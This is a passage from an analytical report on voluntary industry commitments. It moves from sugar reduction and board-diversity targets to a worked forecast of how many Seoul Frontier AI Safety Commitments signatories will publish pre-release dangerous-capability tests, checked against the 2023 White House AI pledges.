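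The difference between 3.5% and 46% exaggerates the effect of the levy. A drinks company can replace sugar with sweetener fairly easily, but sugar also gives a biscuit its bulk and texture. Cereals and yoghurts, which are easier to change than biscuits, are a fairer comparison. They got roughly 14% less sugary under the voluntary programme, which still leaves a large gap. The levy also rewarded a company for getting below a threshold, while a biscuit maker that missed the voluntary target paid nothing.

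### Women on British boards

Britain met a target for women on company boards without a law. In 2011, a government-commissioned review led by Lord Davies recommended that women hold 25% of board seats at the FTSE 100, the hundred largest companies on the London stock exchange, by 2015. Women held about 12.5% of those seats at the time and 26% by October 2015. Britain later met a target of 33% for the 350 largest companies by the end of 2020.

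The women's share would have grown anyway, but probably much more slowly. It grew by about half a percentage point a year before the review and by about three points a year after it.

This target differed from the sugar programme in several ways. Companies had to publish the names of their directors, so anyone could count the women on each board, and regular reports named the companies that lagged. The threat of quotas was also fairly credible. The review said the government should reserve the right to impose them, several European countries already had them, and in 2012 the European Commission proposed a 40% objective for non-executive directors.

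The change was also easy to make. A typical large company had 10 or 11 directors, so the increase required only about 150 more women across 100 companies. Boards could appoint them as part-time non-executive directors when seats became vacant. Executive directorships depend on whom companies promote over many years, and women still held less than 10% of them in 2015.

Ease probably mattered a great deal, since the same companies faced the same publicity over women in executive posts and changed much less there. But the target covered all directors together, so companies could meet it without appointing women to executive posts, which was harder. The case therefore can't show whether a similar target for executives would have failed.

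### Ranking the features

Low cost is the predictor of follow-through with the strongest evidence, because firms keep cheap commitments more often than expensive ones across many different schemes. But it should count for little, or even against the pledge, when estimating additionality, which is how much the pledge changes what a firm would have done anyway.

Regulatory threat comes second. The theory is clear, and the RSPB's count, the hate-speech code and the metal finishers are all consistent with it, but none of them isolates the effect of the threat. Sanctions on individual firms come third. Their mechanism is equally clear, and Bryden and colleagues' tentative conclusion supports them, but much of the evidence comes from agreements that were not very voluntary.

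Outside verification comes fourth because it seems to have little effect without publicity or a penalty. Measurable targets with dates come last as a predictor of effort, though they are the most useful feature for checking later whether firms kept their word. The order of the middle three is a judgement, and better evidence could easily change it.

These features also tend to occur together, so adding up their separate effects will give the wrong answer. A government that cares about a problem is likely to set a clear target, pay for monitoring and threaten legislation. Suppose every pledge had either both a threat and sanctions or neither, and firms kept 60% of those with both and 20% of those with neither. Comparing pledges with and without a threat would show a gap of 40 points, and so would comparing pledges with and without sanctions. Adding both gaps to the 20% would give a forecast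 of 100% for pledges with both features, when the actual rate was 60%.

A single adjustment for the whole combination is safer, preferably one based on past pledges with the same combination. If a new pledge has a threat but no sanctions, we can't tell from this record how much of the 40 points to add. The estimate should range from 20% to 60% unless other cases can narrow it.

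## Estimating follow-through on a new pledge: the Seoul AI commitments

Sixteen organisations accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit. All sixteen accepted the same text. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

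### What the signatories promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, sets out eight commitments. Signatories must assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They must set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how they chose these thresholds and monitor how close each model comes to them. They must also describe how they will keep risks below the thresholds, and not develop or deploy a model if they can't.

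Each firm had to publish a safety framework covering all this by the next summit, in Paris on 10–11 February 2025 (*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, 2025).

The Seoul commitments give firms a lot of discretion. Each firm chooses its own thresholds and may change its approach as long as it explains the change publicly. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available, so a firm whose models lag behind could argue that it has no obligations yet.

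The Seoul commitments have no outside checker and no penalty for breaking them. Firms promise to assign responsibilities and resources internally, and to be open about what they do unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They also promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing risks and compliance.

The UK government added later signatories to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts the total number of signatories at 20.

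### Defining the event

The Seoul commitments are too broad to have a single follow-through rate, so a forecaster has to pick an event that outsiders can observe. The event used here is a signatory running dangerous-capability tests on a new frontier model before release, and publishing what it tested and found, within two years of signing. Only signatories that had not published such tests before May 2024 count. The tests check whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems.

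The Seoul commitments do not ask for exactly this measure, which combines the promise to assess risks with the promise to be open about the assessments. Holding back a dangerous model would matter more, but the occasion may never arise, and outsiders might not know if it did.

The event excludes firms that already followed the practice, because they could succeed by carrying on as before. In its press release, the UK government asked firms to publish frameworks only "where they have not done so already". According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Excluding these three leaves 13 original signatories. Some of those may also have published tests before Seoul, so a forecaster should check their older documents.

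Firms that released no frontier model during the two years belong in a separate group because they had nothing to test. This estimate counts a firm that tested privately but published nothing as a failure, so the share of firms that test at all will be higher than the estimate.

### Choosing a starting rate

The estimate below uses only the record outside AI, which leaves the evidence on AI pledges free to serve as a check.

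In the RSPB data, 18% of voluntary schemes had no low scores on any available measure. The rate was 34% for schemes known to have a policy driver (a law, a financial incentive or a threat of regulation) and 8% for the rest. The Seoul commitments could belong in either group, because the EU was completing its AI Act when firms signed, but the United States, where most of the largest signatories are based, had no federal equivalent. It is safer to start from 18% and then check how much the choice of starting rate changes the estimate.

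That 18% is not the chance that a firm keeps its word. A scheme could score low because few firms joined or because its targets were weak, even if every member did what it promised. To convert it into a rate for firms, one can reuse the earlier illustration, with compliance of 80% in schemes that work and 30% in schemes that don't. Both figures are judgements, though Safe Harbor, where at most 31% of members met the rules tested, suggests that 30% is realistic for a weak scheme. With these figures, the average firm's rate is 0.18 × 80% + 0.82 × 30%, or 39%. Other classes give other results:

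| Class of schemes in the RSPB data | Share that work | Average firm's rate |
|---|---|---|
| No low score, no known policy driver | 8% | 34% |
| Met most targets, non-environmental schemes | 12% | 36% |
| No low score, all schemes | 18% | 39% |
| No low score, with a policy driver | 34% | 47% |
| Met most targets, all schemes | 36% | 48% |

The share of schemes that work varies more than fourfold, while the rate for firms varies by only 14 percentage points. The last row arguably fits the question best because it ignores uptake and ambition. But the RSPB did not publish that measure's split by policy driver, and using the measure would raise the starting rate by only nine points.

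### Adjusting the rate

The 39% is an average over willing and reluctant firms. The working assumption from the late-joiner evidence was that a quarter of signatories are reluctant and follow through half as often as willing ones, which implies rates of 22% for reluctant firms and 45% for willing ones.

The two main signs of reluctance are having done no earlier testing and signing late. The original 16 signatories all signed on the first day, so a firm among them with no earlier testing shows only the first sign. About 33%, halfway between the two rates, seems a fair estimate for such a firm. The 22% rate fits the organisations added in February 2025 better, unless they signed late only because the governments invited them late.

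The follow-through rate could be higher because testing a model costs little compared with training it, the EU's law was coming, and journalists follow these firms closely. But the pledge has no outside checker or penalty and lets each firm set its own thresholds, which pushes the rate down. The older record includes no measurement of the combined effect of these factors, so the central estimate stays at 33%, plus or minus ten points.

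The table shows how the estimate changes when one input changes and the others stay the same:

| Input | Value used | Basis | Alternatives | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of schemes that work | 18% | Measured | 8% to 34% | 29% to 40% |
| Compliance in schemes that work | 80% | Judged | 60% to 100% | 30% to 37% |
| Compliance in schemes that fail | 30% | Judged | 10% to 50% | 19% to 47% |
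| Type of signatory | Halfway | Judged | Reluctant to willing | 22% to 45% |
| Other features | No change | Judged | 10 points either way | 23% to 43% |

The estimate depends most on the compliance rate in failing schemes, because 82% of schemes fail. Researchers have rarely measured that rate. Using the figure for schemes with a policy driver (34%) rather than those without one (8%) changes the estimate much less, despite the large gap between the two figures.

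The five inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. A reasonable range is 15% to 55%, which is a judgement and not a confidence interval.

The 33% estimate also doesn't reflect that firms in the same pledge tend to succeed or fail together. With the same discount for lack of earlier practice, the rate would be about 69% (nine of the 13 firms) if the Seoul commitments turn out to be a scheme that works, and 26% (three firms) if they don't. The 33% estimate implies four firms, which is less likely than three.

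Some firms that test might have done so without signing. In the EPA's own comparison for the 33/50 programme, about a quarter of participants' pollution cuts went beyond what non-participants achieved. That fraction is measured, though disputed, and applying it to AI firms is a judgement. If 33% of firms start publishing tests, a quarter of that is about 8%, or one firm in 13. The evidence on late joiners supports a figure of zero. So a forecaster might expect about four of the 13 firms to start publishing tests, at most one of them because of the pledge.

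### Checking against other AI promises

An earlier AI pledge is a rough check on these figures. Seven firms made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight more firms signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Nine of these 16 firms also signed at Seoul.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides those commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each firm on what it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every item and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

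According to the published abstract, scores averaged 52% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. This means that the average firm had published evidence for about half the indicators, not that half the firms kept their promises. Firms may have met some of those indicators before they signed.

The average is also somewhat inflated. Firms scored 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them got the points automatically because they made no models that produce either. Without the four labelling indicators, the average would be about 47%.

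Firms scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to copy it. The abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 firms at zero. The body of the paper gives 22.9%, apparently because one table shows full marks for Palantir where the text shows zero. Either figure could understate what firms do, since they have good reasons not to describe their security in public.

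Wang and colleagues also found that firms that signed in July 2023 scored higher on average (69.0%) than those that signed in September 2023 (44.6%). The September firms had only two months less to act, so lack of time explains little of the gap. But most of the July firms were also leading developers with more to report. Inflection AI, which signed in July but did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, scored only 37%. The gap is consistent with the older evidence on late joiners, but it does not show that reluctance caused the lower scores.

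One indicator comes close to the event defined above. It measures whether a firm reported its safety evaluations, including those of dangerous capabilities where it could responsibly do so. Five of the 16 firms (31%) did. All five had signed in July 2023, and none of the nine later signatories met the indicator. Not publishing counts as a failure here because the firms had promised to publish.

The 31% is close to the estimate of 33%, but it includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Without them, the rate is 15%, or two of 13 firms (Amazon and Meta). Those 13 include companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, which are less comparable with the Seoul signatories. Among the firms that signed both pledges and had no earlier framework, the rate is two in six (33%). Amazon and Meta may have tested models before they signed, in which case neither would count. This suggests that 33% is more likely to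 be too high than too low, though firms had less than 18 months to act instead of two years.

A smaller case provides similar evidence. At the 2023 Bletchley summit, four major developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet done so. That is a poor start after about six months, but some of the firms may not have had a new model ready.

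The Seoul signatories did better at publishing frameworks. Twelve of the 20 (60%) had published one by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The eight that had not included all three Chinese signatories. The 60% rate is close to the 65% of Climate Leaders firms that set a goal and the 60% of firms that followed up a net-zero commitment with a target. The older record would have given a good forecast for promises to write something.

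In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the quality of all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. These criteria are much stricter than the Seoul text, so a low score does not show that a firm broke its promise. A framework that combined the best practice of every firm would score 54%, so most firms could do considerably better by adopting practices that other firms already use.

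### Reasons to distrust the comparison

The estimate relies on schemes with hundreds or thousands of members, while the Seoul scheme has 20. If four of the 13 firms published tests, the rate would be 31%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 61% even if the firms had acted independently, so almost any outcome would be compatible with the forecast. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* mentions similar commitments by 17 Chinese developers, and tracking those too would roughly double the number of cases.

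Safety tests also benefit the developer, which wants to know what its model can do and to find any dangerous flaw before release. A chemical maker benefits much less from installing a filter. This is a good reason to expect more testing than the older record implies, and to attribute less of that testing to the pledge.

The private value of testing is a weaker reason to expect firms to publish results than to expect them to test. All 16 White House signatories reported what their models could do, which helps to sell them, but only five reported safety evaluations. A firm gains little by reporting that its model might help someone make a weapon. The event being estimated requires publication, so the private value of testing probably justifies raising the estimate by a few points at most.

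Binding law is the most serious problem for this estimate. Firms that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU now have duties under the AI Act, and can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires a safety framework. California's SB-53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a firm's own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

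A firm that began publishing tests in 2026 may therefore have been obeying the law. Follow-through could be well above 33% without being evidence of how well firms keep voluntary pledges. Stopping the count in early 2025, around the Paris deadline, would best exclude the law's effect, but it would give firms less than a year to act. A count over the full two years should separate firms that started before the new duties from those that started after.

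A firm that is legally required to follow its own framework also has a reason to promise less in it. Several platforms withdrew from parts of the EU's disinformation code shortly before it gained legal weight. Stelling and colleagues found that some AI firms had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification, but they do not show that the law was the reason.

### Aviation and nuclear power

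Some researchers would choose a different reference class. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue that industry consortia have been key to making aviation and nuclear power safer. Drawing on both industries, they conclude that voluntary initiatives can use AI firms' own expertise to address emerging risks without overburdening the firms.

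Comparing AI with aviation and nuclear power has advantages. An air crash or a reactor accident could damage a whole industry, as could a disaster involving AI, so each firm has a stake in its competitors' safety. Few firms in the pollution programmes had such a stake.

But these industries also had arrangements that the Seoul text lacks. Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* describes how aviation workers can report safety problems anonymously and without punishment, and how analysts pool the reports to spot dangers early. According to a blog post by Reddy, a federal law made every American nuclear power operator liable for extra insurance payments after a major accident at any plant. Operators therefore had a financial reason to monitor each other. The Seoul signatories face no direct financial loss when another AI firm ignores its commitments.

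Both industries were also under binding regulation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that aviation has mandatory reporting of safety incidents, and that it is easier to agree on what makes an aircraft airworthy than on what an AI evaluation should measure. AI models also change so quickly that a test can soon be out of date. If aviation and nuclear power fit any of the RSPB's classes, it is the class of schemes with a policy driver.

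Simpson and colleagues chose two industries in which voluntary efforts had helped, so their cases can't provide a fair base rate, which would need to include failures. The Center on Long-Term Risk searched more widely for its *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* and found only six efforts that seemed relevant to AI and were reasonably well documented. The report singles out two as the most successful. Even if those two were clear successes and the other four clear failures, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 4% to 78%.

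The two industries are more useful for deciding how to improve a pledge than for predicting what firms will do under this one. The RSPB advises against relying on voluntary schemes where risks are irreversible or poorly understood, as many people believe those of advanced AI are. A follow-through rate of one third might be tolerable for office recycling, but not where a single careless firm could cause a catastrophe. This advice conflicts less with the case for consortia than it seems to, since the RSPB also accepts that voluntary schemes can work well alongside regulation.

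### Common errors

A forecaster can easily count the same feature twice. One who expects the EU's law to matter might start from the 34% for schemes with a policy driver and then add ten points for regulatory threat, even though the 34% already includes that threat. A forecaster could also double-count a firm's lack of earlier practice, which is both part of the event's definition and a sign of reluctance. Applying the full discount for reluctance once for each would cut the starting rate from 39% to 22% and then to 13%, with no new information about the firm.

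Another error is to treat a published framework as evidence that a firm follows it. The 60% of signatories with a framework have kept a promise to publish, but a framework describes what a firm intends to do. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it often remains unclear whether firms adhere to theirs. Anthropic and G42 have committed to outside reviews of their compliance, which would be much better evidence than another reading of their frameworks.

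Forecasters can also miss promises that firms have dropped. Suppose a firm's 2025 framework commits it to test every new frontier model, but its 2026 version requires tests only for models it considers major advances. If the firm then releases a minor update untested, it has broken its 2025 promise while complying with the current framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment.
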